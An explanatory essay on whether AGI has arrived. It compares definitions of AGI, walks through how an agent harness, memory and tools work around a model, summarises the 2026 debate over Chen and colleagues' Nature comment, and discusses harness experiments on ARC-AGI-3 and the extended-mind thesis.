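# Has AGI arrived if what is missing is memory, tool use, persistent identity and self-correction?

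## What do "AGI" and "the missing pieces" mean?

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI with roughly human breadth and level of ability. Beyond that, researchers disagree on most things, including which people to compare a machine with, which abilities count and how to measure them. The disagreement became public in 2026. Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, said on a podcast in March that AGI had arrived. Kahn (2026) reported in *Nvidia’s Jensen Huang says ‘We’ve achieved AGI.’* that he was answering an unusual question, whether AI could start a company and build it up to a value of $1 billion. In September OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, said that AGI might have arrived, or be close, with its new model Astra. Musser wrote in *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent* that AGI had arrived years earlier by some older definitions, and that by others AI systems still lack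 essential faculties.

Supporters of the integration argument say that models are already capable enough for AGI and lack only the parts around them: memory, tools, a lasting identity, self-correction, and connections to software and machines. Whether a system without these parts is an unfinished AGI or not an AGI at all depends on the definition of AGI.

### Where the term came from

Mark Gubrud, then a graduate student at the University of Maryland, first used the phrase "artificial general intelligence" in *Nanotechnology and International Security* (1997), a conference paper about the arms races that new technologies might set off. Gubrud meant machines that match or exceed the human brain "in complexity and speed", reason with general knowledge, and can replace human intelligence in almost any industrial or military operation. They did not have to be conscious.

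Few people noticed the paper. In the early 2000s Shane Legg, who later co-founded the AI company DeepMind, independently suggested the same phrase when the researcher Ben Goertzel needed a book title. Goertzel recalls in *Who coined the term “AGI”?* that he thought the working title, "Real AI", was too controversial. He did not much love Legg's suggestion either, but he liked the alternatives less. The book's definition, which Kahn quotes, requires "a reasonable degree of self-understanding and autonomous self-control" and the ability to learn to solve problems that were unknown when the system was built. The early idea of AGI therefore included learning after training and something close to self-correction.

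The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell explained in Scientific American's *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where’s the Finish Line?* that the term "AGI" suited researchers who thought their field had narrowed to single tasks such as chess. She said that common definitions later stopped involving the physical world, as robots kept struggling with doorknobs and laundry, and AGI came to mean what a person can do at a computer with an internet connection.

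### Four kinds of definition

The best-known definition today is economic. In its 2018 charter, OpenAI describes AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". To show that a system meets this definition, someone would need to list the work that people pay for and compare the system with the people who do it. The system would have to do better than those people, not just as well, on most of the list while working largely on its own. The charter contains no such list and leaves open whether physical work counts.

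Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues at Google DeepMind argued in *Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI* (2023) that this definition is too narrow, because artistic creativity and emotional intelligence may have no clear price, and too demanding, because laws or social objections may keep a system from doing valuable work it is capable of. They proposed a grid instead. One side is generality, the range of tasks a system can handle. The other is performance, which they measure against adults who have the relevant skill, so a test of English writing compares the system only with people who are literate and fluent in English. A system can rank high on one side and low on the other. Musser's example is a pocket calculator, which is superhuman but narrow.

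| Level | Performance | Narrow systems, as rated in 2023 | General systems, as rated in 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0: No AI | none | calculator software | people doing piecework through a website |
| 1: Emerging | equal to an unskilled person or somewhat better | simple rule-based programs | ChatGPT, Bard, Llama 2, Gemini |
| 2: Competent | at least the 50th percentile of skilled adults | voice assistants such as Siri | none yet |
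| 3: Expert | at least the 90th percentile | the image generator DALL-E 2 | none yet |
| 4: Virtuoso | at least the 99th percentile | the Go program AlphaGo | none yet |
| 5: Superhuman | better than every human | the protein-structure program AlphaFold | none yet |

A general system is at a given level if it reaches that level on most non-physical tasks, which must include learning new skills. Morris and colleagues think that Level 2, "Competent AGI", comes closest to what most people have meant by the term, while OpenAI's definition fits Level 4 (called "Exceptional" in a later version of the paper) better. They do not provide the tasks, and they hesitate to name a pass mark, though they expect it to be very high but below 100%. It is easier to prove that a system falls short, because this takes only some tasks that people can typically do and the system cannot.

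Two of their rules are important to the integration argument. The first is to judge capabilities, not processes, so a system need not think as people do or be conscious. The second is to judge potential, not deployment. A system can qualify without being in use, but somebody still has to build it and demonstrate that it can do the tasks. A model that would reach Level 2 with a better memory therefore hasn't reached it yet.

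In the same paper, though, Morris and colleagues rated DALL-E 2 "Expert" for the quality of its pictures, but added that it might be only "Competent" in practice because most users could not write instructions that brought out its best work. Supporters of the integration argument think AI in general has hidden ability of this kind. The comparison works only if a lack of memory hides skills a system already has, as a clumsy interface would, rather than being a missing skill itself.

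Morris and colleagues also rate autonomy on a separate scale, from a person doing everything to an AI acting as a fully independent agent. People could therefore build an AGI and use it only as a tool. OpenAI's definition, however, requires high autonomy.

Both definitions so far rest on what a system can do. François Chollet, an AI researcher, thinks that this is the wrong thing to measure, because developers can "buy" skill at any known task with enough built-in knowledge or training data. Chollet (2019), in *On the Measure of Intelligence*, instead defines intelligence as "skill-acquisition efficiency over a scope of tasks", after allowing for three things:

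- priors, meaning what the system knew before it started;
- experience, meaning how much practice it had;
- generalization difficulty, meaning how far the test departs from the practice.

Chollet defines generalization difficulty as a ratio between 0 and 1 that compares two programs. The test program is the shortest one that does well enough on the test, and the practice program is the shortest one that does perfectly during practice. The ratio is the share of the test program that someone who already had the practice program would still have to write. If the practice program also passes the test, the ratio is zero and the task requires no generalization. Of two systems with the same priors and the same practice, the more intelligent is the one that ends up with more skill.

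On this view, general intelligence is a matter of degree, so dating AGI's arrival requires a threshold. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Series*, a set of puzzle tests that grew out of Chollet's paper, defines AGI as "a system that can match the learning efficiency of humans". Checking whether a system meets that threshold would require tasks that neither the system nor its developers had seen, and a count of how much practice the system and a group of people each needed. The latest test, ARC-AGI-3, puts AI agents into unfamiliar interactive environments where they must work out the goal themselves.

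In one example from Chollet's formal version, the "intelligent system" is the procedure that trains a network to play games, and the finished network is only a "skill program", a fixed product of intelligence. Today's language models do not fit this division neatly, because they can also learn a new task from examples in the text they are given, although this learning does not change the network.

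The fourth kind of definition is a profile of mental abilities. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026), also from Google DeepMind, lists ten faculties drawn from psychology and neuroscience. Eight are basic: perception, generation (producing speech, text or actions), attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition (knowing and controlling one's own thinking) and executive functions such as planning. The other two, problem solving and social cognition, combine the basic ones. Burnell and colleagues propose to test a system on each faculty with tasks it has not seen before, and to give the same tasks to a representative sample of adults with at least a secondary education. A chart would then show where the system stands among those people on each faculty.

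They set no single pass mark. They say a system that beats the median person on all ten faculties is "likely to perform well in many real-world contexts", while a serious weakness in even one would show that it lacks the generality of human intelligence. Kahn took this to mean that AGI requires at least the median on all ten, which is a natural reading but goes further than the paper does. The test is in one respect easier than Morris and colleagues' grid, because it compares systems with average adults rather than average skilled adults. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) does turn a similar list of ten abilities into a score, on which OpenAI's GPT-5 reached 57%.

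### One request, step by step

People who say "the model" is good enough are talking about one part of a larger system. Suppose a bookkeeper asks an AI agent to check whether a customer has paid invoice 4471 and to send a reminder if not.

The agent is built around a model, which is the trained neural network by itself. The model's behaviour depends on its weights, the numbers inside it that are set during training and normally stay fixed in use. The model turns text into more text and cannot access the company's accounts on its own. The harness is the software around the model that controls what the model receives, what it keeps from earlier work and which tools it can use.

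The bookkeeper's message goes first to the harness, which combines it with standing instructions from the developer, a description of each available tool, and perhaps a saved note on how this company words its reminders. All of this has to fit into the context window, the limited amount of text or other data that the model can take into account at one time. The harness then runs the model on the combined input.

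The model outputs a tool call, a short piece of structured text with the name of a tool (here the invoice search) and the number 4471. This text has no effect until the harness reads it, checks that the agent has permission and runs the search. The result is that the invoice is unpaid and three weeks overdue. The harness adds this result to the context window and runs the model again. This time the model outputs a call to the e-mail tool with a draft of the reminder, and the harness may be set up to ask the bookkeeper for approval before sending it. After the e-mail has gone, the model runs a third time and produces an ordinary sentence saying that the customer had not paid and that a reminder is on its way. Because this output contains no tool call, the harness shows it to the bookkeeper and stops.

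A system is a model together with its harness, memory, tools and permissions. An agent is a system that pursues a goal over many steps by acting and observing the results.

The job does not change the model's weights. If the bookkeeper returns the next morning, the model retains nothing about invoice 4471, and the agent can resume work on it only if the harness saved a record and puts it into the new context window. A long job can also fill the context window before it ends. The usual remedy is compaction, which replaces the long history with a summary so that work can continue. No step in the bookkeeper's example provides continual learning, which is lasting improvement from experience after training has ended.

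One could test either the model or the system for AGI. Burnell and colleagues recommend testing the whole system, including its built-in tools, because companies often do not disclose how their products work inside and the parts may be hard to separate. The drawback, they acknowledge, is that the same model then looks more or less intelligent depending on its harness, as if a person became more intelligent when given a calculator. Tools can also spoil a test: if a system looks up historical events on the internet, the test no longer measures how much history it remembers. They say the people in the comparison group should at least have the same tools.

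### The four missing pieces

The bookkeeper's agent can also illustrate what the integration argument says is missing.

- **Memory** is the ability to keep information over time and retrieve it when it matters, for example that this customer asked last month for more time to pay.
- **Tool use** is the ability to act through things outside the model, from an invoice search to a robot arm.
- **Persistent identity** is being the same identifiable agent over time, with continuous memory, commitments and goals, so that a promise made to the customer in March still binds the agent in June.
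- **Self-correction** is noticing and repairing one's own errors without being told of them, such as a reminder sent to the wrong customer.

None of the four definitions treats all of these alike.

| Definition | Memory | Tool use | Persistent identity | Self-correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's charter | counts through its effects on work | counts through its effects on work | counts only if the work depends on it | counts through its effects on work |
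| *Levels of AGI* | counts through its effects, but learning new skills is a requirement | open question for each test | no mention | judging one's own performance belongs in the tests; repair counts through its effects |
| Chollet | part of intelligence, though the basic version starts each task afresh | no mention | no mention | counts through its effects on learning |
| DeepMind's taxonomy | a requirement: one of the ten faculties | a requirement, under generation | no mention | a requirement, under metacognition |

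Under OpenAI's definition, the pieces matter only insofar as they help the agent do its work. If the agent uses a folder of saved notes and handles invoices better than people do, it doesn't matter that the model itself retains nothing. But if the agent loses track of customers and the work suffers, it fails, no matter how well the model does each step.

DeepMind's taxonomy goes furthest the other way, with separate entries for noticing errors and for correcting them, and several for memory, including prospective memory, the ability to remember a planned action at the right time. But Burnell and colleagues consider how well a system keeps track of information, not how it does so, so a database in the software harness could in principle count as memory. They are stricter about learning, where they want systems to acquire new knowledge and skills and retain them over time.

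Chollet's definition supports the integration argument least. Under it, better notes and more tools may raise a system's skill, but they raise its intelligence only if the system then needs less practice to master something new. Adding parts around a model that learns inefficiently would not be enough to make it AGI.

Persistent identity is the only missing piece that none of the four definitions explicitly requires. The taxonomy comes closest, with entries for maintaining goals and for knowing one's own habits, but a system could have both without being the same agent from one month to the next. If AGI does require a lasting identity, it must be because some jobs run for months, and customers and colleagues need to be able to hold someone to what was agreed.

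## Why do some researchers say that today's models are already AGI?

Two philosophers, a computer scientist and a linguist argued in the journal Nature that large language models (LLMs), the kind of model behind ChatGPT, are already AGI. Their comment, *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?* (Chen, Belkin and colleagues, 2026), contradicts the integration argument, whose supporters think that today's models still need something added to them. If the four are right, better memory or a lasting identity might make AGI more useful, but neither is needed to reach it.

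### The argument step by step

Chen and colleagues don't begin with a strict definition. They begin with cases that hardly anyone disputes (a person has general intelligence, a pocket calculator doesn't) and work out what separates them. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Individual people have general intelligence.
2. General intelligence consists of enough breadth and depth. Breadth means abilities in several domains, such as mathematics, language and practical reasoning, and depth means doing well in them. Clear cases, such as ordinary people, show how much is enough.
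3. It does not require perfection, mastery of every subject, a human way of thinking or superhuman ability.
4. People cannot look inside each other's heads, so they infer intelligence from conversation and problem-solving. No single test settles the matter, but evidence accumulates. The same should go for machines.
5. LLMs already provide more of this evidence than anyone demands of a single person.
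6. None of the abilities that LLMs lack is necessary for general intelligence.
7. General intelligence is therefore the best explanation of what LLMs do.

Step 3 is partly about fairness. "Almost all cognitive tasks that a human can do" could mean the tasks one person can do or the tasks all the world's experts can do together, and no one person meets the second standard.

The evidence in step 5 comes in three levels, which Erika Johnson summarised for the University of California. The Turing-test level requires basic literacy and adequate conversation. The expert level requires gold-medal results at olympiads, PhD-level problem-solving in several fields, and competent creative and practical reasoning. The superhuman level requires revolutionary discoveries. Chen and colleagues say that the best LLMs have reached the first two levels, and that the third should not be required because few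 people reach it. Johnson cites a March 2025 experiment on conversation in which judges identified OpenAI's GPT-4.5 as the human 73% of the time, more often than they identified the actual people as human.

### Is behaviour enough?

Critics objected to step 4 first. The philosopher Tim Maudlin argued in the comments on Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?* that a large enough look-up table, with a stored answer for every possible input, could pass any typed test without being intelligent. Maudlin says people can safely judge each other by behaviour because they already know that the other person has a normal human brain and isn't cheating with a phone, whereas what they know about a computer is quite different.

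Behaviour doesn't prove intelligence, but Chen and colleagues need only the weaker claim that intelligence explains the behaviour better than other explanations do. Stored answers are a poor explanation of LLMs' behaviour, because nobody could have stored the answers to problems that people wrote after training ended.

Vannacci (2026), in *AI and the human mind*, a letter to Nature, proposed a different explanation of LLMs' behaviour. In Vannacci's view, scientists don't fully understand how human minds produce behaviour, but engineers do know how LLMs work. LLMs predict the next token (a word or part of one), and training optimises these predictions. Vannacci thinks this mechanism explains the behaviour without any need to appeal to intelligence. But by this standard, people would no longer count as intelligent once neuroscientists had fully explained the brain. Engineers can also know what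 a network was trained to do without knowing how it does it. According to *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), researchers assessing whether LLMs are intelligent can now supplement behaviour with evidence about what a model represents internally and how it uses those representations.

I think a better objection concerns what one skill tells us about another.

In people, one skill often predicts others. Someone who can explain a contract, for example, can almost certainly remember having read it. The Yale Review's *Jagged Intelligence* denies that this holds for AI. Psychologists call a related pattern "general intelligence": people who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others, and a single underlying score typically accounts for 40–60% of the variation between people. In *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, Krakauer (2026) looked for this pattern in 39 models and 14 benchmarks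 (standard tests). Across four benchmarks, a single score accounted for 92% of the variation between models from 2023 and early 2024, but 64% among models released from September 2024 on.

LLM scores do rise and fall together, at least as closely as people's. But the 64% comes from only four models, and part of the pattern arises because newer models are better at everything. The four benchmarks cover only knowledge, mathematics and coding. One would assume that a person with good results on them could also keep track of a customer for a month, but a model's ability to do so has to be tested separately.

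### The ten objections

Chen and colleagues answer ten objections. Five of them have little to do with the missing pieces:

- **LLMs are "stochastic parrots" that only recombine their training data.** Parrots should fail at new problems, yet LLMs have reached gold-medal level at mathematics competitions, which set new problems every year.
- **They have no model of the world.** Having one, Chen and colleagues reply, takes only the ability to predict what would happen if circumstances were different.
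- **They understand only words.** Language is an extremely powerful way of compressing knowledge about reality, and many current models process images and sound too.
- **They bring too little economic benefit.** Profit may result from general intelligence but doesn't define it. This puts Chen and colleagues at odds with OpenAI's charter.
- **Their intelligence is alien.** The human brain is only one way to build a mind.

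The other five matter more here, because they decide whether a missing piece counts against generality.

Chen and colleagues argue that intelligence doesn't require a body, since people would call an alien intelligent even if it communicated only by radio. The physicist Stephen Hawking dealt with the world almost entirely through text and synthesised speech, and was no less intelligent for it. In the Daily Nous discussion, Daniel Story objected that their comment starts from the idea of a system that can do almost all the cognitive tasks a human can do, and some of those tasks involve controlling movement. The radio alien may be intelligent and still not fit that description. Will Conner added that critics who insist on a body often care less about limbs than about feedback, meaning the ability to act, see what happens and adapt. The Hawking example is a good answer to critics who require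 limbs, but it doesn't answer Conner's point well, because software can provide feedback without a body.

Their reply on agency is similar. They accept that LLMs don't form independent goals, and that even coding agents typically start work only when a user gives them a task. But they argue that the Oracle of Delphi, imagined as a system that answers accurately whenever someone asks, would count as intelligent without ever starting anything. They seem right that intelligence doesn't require starting work unprompted, since an employee who does only what the boss asks can be very bright. But Conner worried that general intelligence requires forming new goals in response to new situations and pursuing them adaptively. Even that employee does this routinely, for instance by tracking down a missing invoice that nobody mentioned, while the oracle only has to answer the question.

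Chen and colleagues' general rule of separating what intelligence requires from what people happen to have through evolution also applies to the objection that LLMs have no sense of self. David Duffy, another Daily Nous commenter, compared LLMs to patients with Korsakoff's syndrome, a severe memory disorder, who are still generally intelligent even when they can't recall earlier conversations. The comparison is helpful, but it also shows a limitation, since such a patient couldn't run a company's accounts alone.

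A commenter on Leiter Reports' *Do LLMs already have human-level intelligence?* (2026) raised the more basic question of what is supposed to be intelligent. It could be GPT-5 as a whole or one conversation with GPT-5. The distinction hardly matters for many skills, since anyone can test the same weights again, but it matters more for memory. For example, the weights may store a lot of knowledge about chemistry, while a customer's name is stored only in the conversation.

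Critics say that children pick up concepts from a few examples, whereas LLMs need enormous amounts of data. Chen and colleagues reply that a chess master who took ten years to reach mastery plays just as well as one who took a year. That is true of chess, but the two may differ a lot in how quickly they learn a second game. Chollet defines intelligence in terms of this difference, so anyone who accepts his definition will think the reply misses the point. A chess master also continues to learn after reaching mastery, whereas a model with fixed weights learns only from what its context window contains, and that learning doesn't last. The lack of lasting learning after release is a separate gap from slow learning before it, and the chess example covers only the slow learning.

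Finally, LLMs "hallucinate", meaning they confidently state falsehoods. Chen and colleagues say that this is becoming rarer and that people also have false memories and biases, which they often assert confidently. In *Humans versus Machines*, Marcus answers that model errors come from a different process. A different process wouldn't by itself make the errors worse, but it might if it made them harder to predict. Another Daily Nous commenter said that a philosophy professor can tell you roughly where their knowledge runs out, and that their actual mistakes would probably fall beyond that point. If a model can't do the same, its error rate matters less than how hard it is for the model, or anyone else, to know when to check its answers.

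### Benchmarks and moved goalposts

The best-known reply came from two Italian professors, Quattrociocchi and Capraro, and the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus. *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated* expands on their short letter to Nature, *Statistical approximation is not general intelligence* (2026). They accuse Chen and colleagues of mistaking test results for general intelligence and of changing what AGI means.

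They argue that benchmarks isolate narrow skills and leave out the complications of real situations. Developers can also train for them. Years ago, the chatbot Eugene Goostman "passed" a Turing test by using conversational tricks on gullible judges. More recently, medical models gave accurate answers even when researchers withheld key inputs, but their answers became unstable when the questions changed slightly. A model that gets the diagnosis right without the information it needs is probably relying on some pattern in the test.

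They also describe a study in which LLMs and people rated the reliability of news sources. The two often reached the same verdict, but when the evidence was thin or conflicting, people lowered their confidence or withheld judgment, while the models tended to stay confident. This is better evidence than the general complaint about benchmarks because it identifies a specific ability, judging one's own uncertainty, in which models and people can differ even when their verdicts match.

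Salvaggio (2026), in *The Illusion of AGI, or What Language Models Can Do Without Thought*, goes further and calls the whole approach circular, since engineers build LLMs to produce the signs of thought that the tests look for. Salvaggio makes an exception for code, which either runs or doesn't. That exception is large, because it also covers mathematical proofs and any other work that someone can check without considering how it was produced.

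The charge of redefinition is only half right. Quattrociocchi and colleagues say that AGI originally meant robust, flexible competence across many environments, and that economic definitions came later. But Gubrud's 1997 definition was already partly about replacing people at work. Their case is stronger on learning and self-control, which the definition in Goertzel's book included and which Chen and colleagues treat as optional. The blog post *Turing cycles* (2026) makes a similar complaint, that Chen and colleagues' comment shifts from "general intelligence" to "AGI", a term that brings to mind the robots of science fiction. Its author regards human-level intelligence as a tangle of related abilities, and so answers Chen and colleagues' question with yes in one sense and no in another.

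Quattrociocchi and colleagues want reliable performance in unfamiliar situations, a standard many people might not meet. Kilov (2026) gives several examples in *Emergence is Overrated*, a reply to a different paper. Radiologists are no better than anyone else at finding Waldo in a picture book. Neurologists do poorly at diagnosing heart patients. When researchers changed the rules of bridge, experts had more trouble adapting than novices. In one classic experiment, participants read about a general who splits up an army to attack a fortress from several directions, and then had to work out how to destroy a tumour with rays without harming the tissue around it. The same idea solves both problems, but without a hint only 3 of 15 people found the solution. Kilov concludes that if brittle, specialised skill counts as intelligence in people, a large enough collection of such skills should count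 as general intelligence in a machine.

This is a strong answer to anyone who demands flawless transfer between fields, but it is weaker when it comes to learning. The neurologist can retrain as a cardiologist, and the bridge players presumably get used to the new rules. Kilov's cases show how narrow people's skills are at a given moment, but much of people's generality is their ability to learn new skills.

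Some examples on both sides are now out of date. Quattrociocchi and colleagues played down AI proofs of open problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős, because some of these had stayed open through obscurity and the models mostly recombined known techniques. By late 2026 AI had solved some of the most famous open problems in mathematics, and obscurity can't explain why those had stayed open. Their remark that LLMs struggle with long tasks is also out of date, because agents now often finish software jobs that would take a skilled person a day or more. Some of their economic evidence was already old when they used it, since the workplace studies they cite date from 2023. This progress mostly helps Chen and colleagues' case. They had treated revolutionary discoveries as too much to fairly demand, and AI has begun to make them in mathematics. None of this settles whether a model can learn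 lastingly from its work or notice when it is wrong.

### Can several gaps count if no single one does?

The sixth step is the weakest. Chen and colleagues defend it one ability at a time, using Hawking to argue about bodies, the oracle about agency and the slow chess master about learning. Each case suggests that something can be generally intelligent without one particular ability, but it doesn't follow that something can be generally intelligent without all of them. Hawking could hardly move, but he set his own goals, remembered his work for decades and changed his mind about it.

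The oracle is their best example, since it lacks both a body and goals. But they stipulate that its answers are accurate, so at most it shows that a system can do without both if it is completely reliable, which LLMs are not.

How much should several gaps count? Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, put the question mathematically, using the ten ability scores from *A Definition of AGI*. An ordinary average lets strengths make up for weaknesses. Fourati uses a family of averages instead:

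score = ((s₁ᵖ + s₂ᵖ + … + sₙᵖ) / n)^(1/p)

s₁ to sₙ are the scores on the n abilities, and p controls how much a strength can offset a weakness. The formula gives the ordinary average at p = 1, the geometric mean as p approaches 0, and the harmonic mean, the strictest of the three, at p = −1. A system that scores 90 on one ability and 10 on another gets 50, 30 and 18 respectively.

| Type of average | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
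|---|---|---|
| Ordinary average (p = 1) | 27% | 58% |
| Geometric mean (p = 0) | 0% | 16% |
| Harmonic mean (p = −1) | 0% | 0% |
| Fourati's measure, averaged over p from −1 to 1 | 7% | 24% |

GPT-5 does so badly on the strict averages because of a single score, a zero for storing long-term memories. (A true zero would make the geometric mean zero as well, so Fourati replaces zeros with a tiny positive number.) When Fourati raised that score to 30% and left the rest alone, the ordinary average rose only from 58% to 61%, but the geometric mean rose from 16% to about 55%. This result supports the integration argument by illustrating how much one missing part might matter, and it counts against the view that AGI arrived without that part.

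However, the formula doesn't determine which p is correct. A person with profound amnesia would also score close to zero on the harmonic mean, and few would deny that this person has general intelligence. Fourati himself considers the strictest averages too harsh.

Bakshi (2026), in *What General Intelligence Requires*, proposes a more practical test. A property is necessary for general intelligence only if a system without it could not acquire and use skills across some substantial class of domains. Bakshi lists 23 candidates and argues that progress on one cannot substitute for progress on the others. A reader who doubts the list can still use the test, and can apply it to several missing properties at once.

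If the bookkeeper's agent has no lasting memory but reliably catches its own mistakes, it can leave itself accurate notes and pick up the work the next day. An agent that misses mistakes but has a good memory at least has a full record to check when a customer complains. An agent that lacks both can write down a wrong payment date, treat it as fact in the next session, and send reminders to people who have already paid. Because each ability can partly make up for the lack of the other, lacking several can count against generality even if no single one is necessary, at least for work that runs over weeks without a person checking it.

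## Should AGI be judged by the model alone or by the whole system?

Supporters of the integration argument accept that today's agents lose track of things and make mistakes, but they mostly blame the software around the model. If they are right, testing the model alone would understate what AI can already do, and so would testing a badly built system.

### The argument and its supporters

Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, said in a July 2026 interview, *OpenAI President Greg Brockman* (2026), that OpenAI is trying to build an AGI, that what people have used since ChatGPT came out is a language model, and that there is "a big gap between these". When ChatGPT launched in 2022, it had no memory, no tools and no knowledge of the user's situation. Brockman compared this to hiring a colleague with a PhD in every field and several Nobel prizes, who wouldn't be very useful if you never invited them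 to meetings.

*2026*, by the venture capital firm Sequoia Capital, goes further and says that AGI is already here. It defines AGI as "the ability to figure things out", which takes knowledge, reasoning and the ability to iterate towards an answer. In its main example, a company founder asks an agent to find someone to run developer relations. The agent starts with job titles, finds them uninformative, switches to conference talks, and checks which speakers have a real following online. After 31 minutes it has one candidate and a draft e-mail, but the example doesn't report whether the candidate was any good. Sequoia admits that agents still lose context and sometimes "charge confidently down exactly the wrong path", but calls such failures "increasingly fixable".

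*AGI is Here*, a late February 2026 post on the forum LessWrong, most directly attributes what is missing to the harness. Its author would have expected an AGI to think, plan, achieve goals and attempt most tasks a person can. In the author's view, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3, then the newest models from Anthropic and OpenAI, clearly do the first three. They can't make a peanut butter sandwich, but the author thinks this is more a limitation of their harnesses than of the models, and that a few weeks of work and some advances in robotics would fix it. The post calls the result "minimum viable AGI".

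OpenAI sells the parts that Brockman says are missing, including Codex, an agent that connects to a user's e-mail and calendar. Sequoia says in its essay that "We are investors" and lists AI products that readers can "hire". Both companies have a financial reason to describe the remaining work as manageable. The forum author had a different reason to say that AGI is here, which was to alarm people into acting on the risks of AI.

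Put together, their argument has roughly four premises:

1. An AGI is a system that can handle about the same range of cognitive work as people.
2. Today's models already know enough and reason well enough for this.
3. Where agents still fail, the main cause is missing memory, tools, lasting identity, self-correction or access, rather than weak reasoning.
4. Engineers can add these parts to existing models without a fundamental discovery.

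Brockman's own account complicates the third premise. In 2023 OpenAI tried to connect ChatGPT to other software through "plugins", and he says that this failed "because the models weren't ready". He says the idea was right, but a model could handle only about three connections before it started to forget things. Engineers had already built the connections, but they became useful only after the models improved. Sequoia similarly attributes long-running agents to both better harnesses and reinforcement learning, which changes the model's weights by rewarding successful behaviour.

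### One argument, two conclusions

Even if all four premises are true, they don't settle whether AGI has arrived. People who accept them can still disagree about whether AGI exists once only engineering remains, or only once there is a complete, working system.

Both views appear in the comments under *AGI is Here*. One commenter says that AGI isn't "here" but "latent", because no current model deserves the name, though people could build an AGI without fundamentally new technology. Another already calls the models a general intelligence, but thinks they are "one unhobbling away" from satisfying everyone. According to Axios' *“Welcome to the AGI era,” OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026), Brockman described AGI in July as something OpenAI was still building, but in September he personally believed that the company had reached it. His September statement accompanied the release of a new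 model, which counts somewhat against the idea that the earlier models were already good enough.

The stricter conclusion seems closer to how people talk about other inventions. It also fits Morris and colleagues' rule of judging a system by its potential, not its deployment, since that rule still requires that someone has built the system. The claim that "only engineering remains" is also a forecast. One of the forum commenters thought that better harnesses could soon produce a crude self-improving AI, but was wary of this feeling because the same reasoning would have led to the same prediction a year earlier. Another thought that continual learning needs a new architecture, which might take six months or six years. Hardly anyone will care later which conclusion was right if the work takes six months, but if it takes six years, those who announced AGI in 2026 will have been wrong about something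 important.

### Adding a part to the same model

The third premise is the easiest to test. Researchers can keep the model's weights fixed, add the supposedly missing part, and see whether the gap closes.

The reasoning behind this test is that an able system can fail for reasons unrelated to the ability in question. *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation* (2024) uses the term "auxiliary oversight" for the mistake of treating every failure as proof that the ability is absent. For example, a model asked to judge whether a sentence is grammatical needs a grasp of grammar, but it also has to produce an explicit verdict, which is a separate task. It may fail at the verdict and still use grammar correctly.

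Suppose the bookkeeper's agent sends a reminder to a customer who has already asked for more time. A developer then gives the same model a searchable record of past e-mails. If the agent now treats such customers as well as a competent bookkeeper would, it had been missing a part. If it still sends the reminder, the model may be unable to tell which e-mails matter, but the failure doesn't prove this, because the developer may have built a poor search tool.

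A high score can mislead too, because a harness written for one task can supply the intelligence that the task is meant to measure. ARC Prize demonstrated this with a harness that scores 100% on all the public games in ARC-AGI-3 by replaying moves that people made, so the model contributes nothing.

Most cases are less clear. ARC Prize's paper on the test, *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), describes researchers who built harnesses while looking at only three of the games. On a variant of a fourth game, one harness raised Claude Opus 4.6's score from 0% to 97.1%. On a fifth game, the score stayed at 0%. ARC Prize concluded that such harnesses are not a useful way to measure progress towards AGI. That seems right about the harness as a whole, but the result on the fourth game is evidence that the model could do more than its unaided score suggested.

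Lehmann and Vahdati (2026) say in *Can LLMs Improve Their Own Harness?* that when people redesign the harness for every new task, what improves is "the engineer's understanding, transferred into the system by hand". They therefore ran a stricter test in which each model had to write its own harness, using a general coding tool that stayed the same throughout. The model built a program for playing ARC-AGI-3, received the results from five games, and could revise its program twice without human help. They then scored every version on twenty other games, combining the levels completed with how few moves the system needed compared with people.

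Final scores for the 27 runs ranged from zero to nearly perfect. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra did best, with scores from 92.6 to 97.6. The harnesses that Anthropic's Opus 5 wrote averaged about 40 after both revisions, but the same model scores 100 on every public game with *Tycho*, a harness that people developed. Opus 5 can evidently play these games with the right software, but it couldn't write software that good itself.

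A low score in this experiment could mean that a model wrote a bad harness or that it played badly. To find out which, Lehmann and Vahdati had some models play through harnesses that other models had written. Two weak players, Terra and Luna, did no better with harnesses written by Sol, a stronger model, so they were limited by their own ability rather than by a missing part. Sol scored close to zero when it played through Sonnet's harnesses, so those harnesses were bad enough to hold back a good player. Swapping harnesses is probably the cleanest way to separate the two explanations, but the experiment covers only one set of public games, which some of the models may have seen in training.

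The line between model and harness also moves. Chain of thought, in which a model writes out its reasoning step by step, began as an outside technique for GPT-3. ARC Prize traces a path from that technique to o1, which OpenAI sold as a model with this reasoning built in. ARC Prize supplies no harness or tools for its official ranking, but it acknowledges that a company may run its own tools behind the interface, where testers can't see them, so a ranking of models alone may include some systems.

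### Otto's notebook

Philosophers argued about where a thinking system ends long before anyone built a harness. *The Extended Mind* (Clark and Chalmers, 1998) proposed that a process outside the head is part of thinking if we would call it thinking when the brain did it. One example is the computer game Tetris, in which players fit falling shapes into gaps. Turning a shape in the mind takes about a second, while choosing and pressing the rotation button takes about 0.3 seconds. Players also press the button to find out whether a shape would fit, which replaces some of the turning they would otherwise do in their minds.

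Clark and Chalmers's best-known example is Otto, who has Alzheimer's disease and writes what he needs to know in a notebook. To visit the Museum of Modern Art, he looks up the address and walks to 53rd Street. Inga, who has a healthy memory, recalls the address and walks there too. Clark and Chalmers say that Inga believed the museum was on 53rd Street even before she thought about it, and that Otto did too, because his notebook plays the role of her memory. They add a twin whose brain is identical to Otto's but whose notebook has 51st Street as the address, so he walks there instead. Similarly, two copies of one model can behave differently because they have different notes.

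Not every notebook qualifies, but Otto's does because he rarely acts without consulting it, can easily get the information, and trusts what he finds. Clark and Chalmers add, less firmly, that he consciously accepted the information in the past.

Clark and Chalmers also discuss an objection that someone who wants to test models alone could raise. It holds that the real mind is the "Naked Mind", the set of abilities that a person can take anywhere, and that everything else is an add-on. They agree that this core is interesting in its own right, but they argue that it is special because it is reliably available, and that a notebook or a calculator can be reliably available too.

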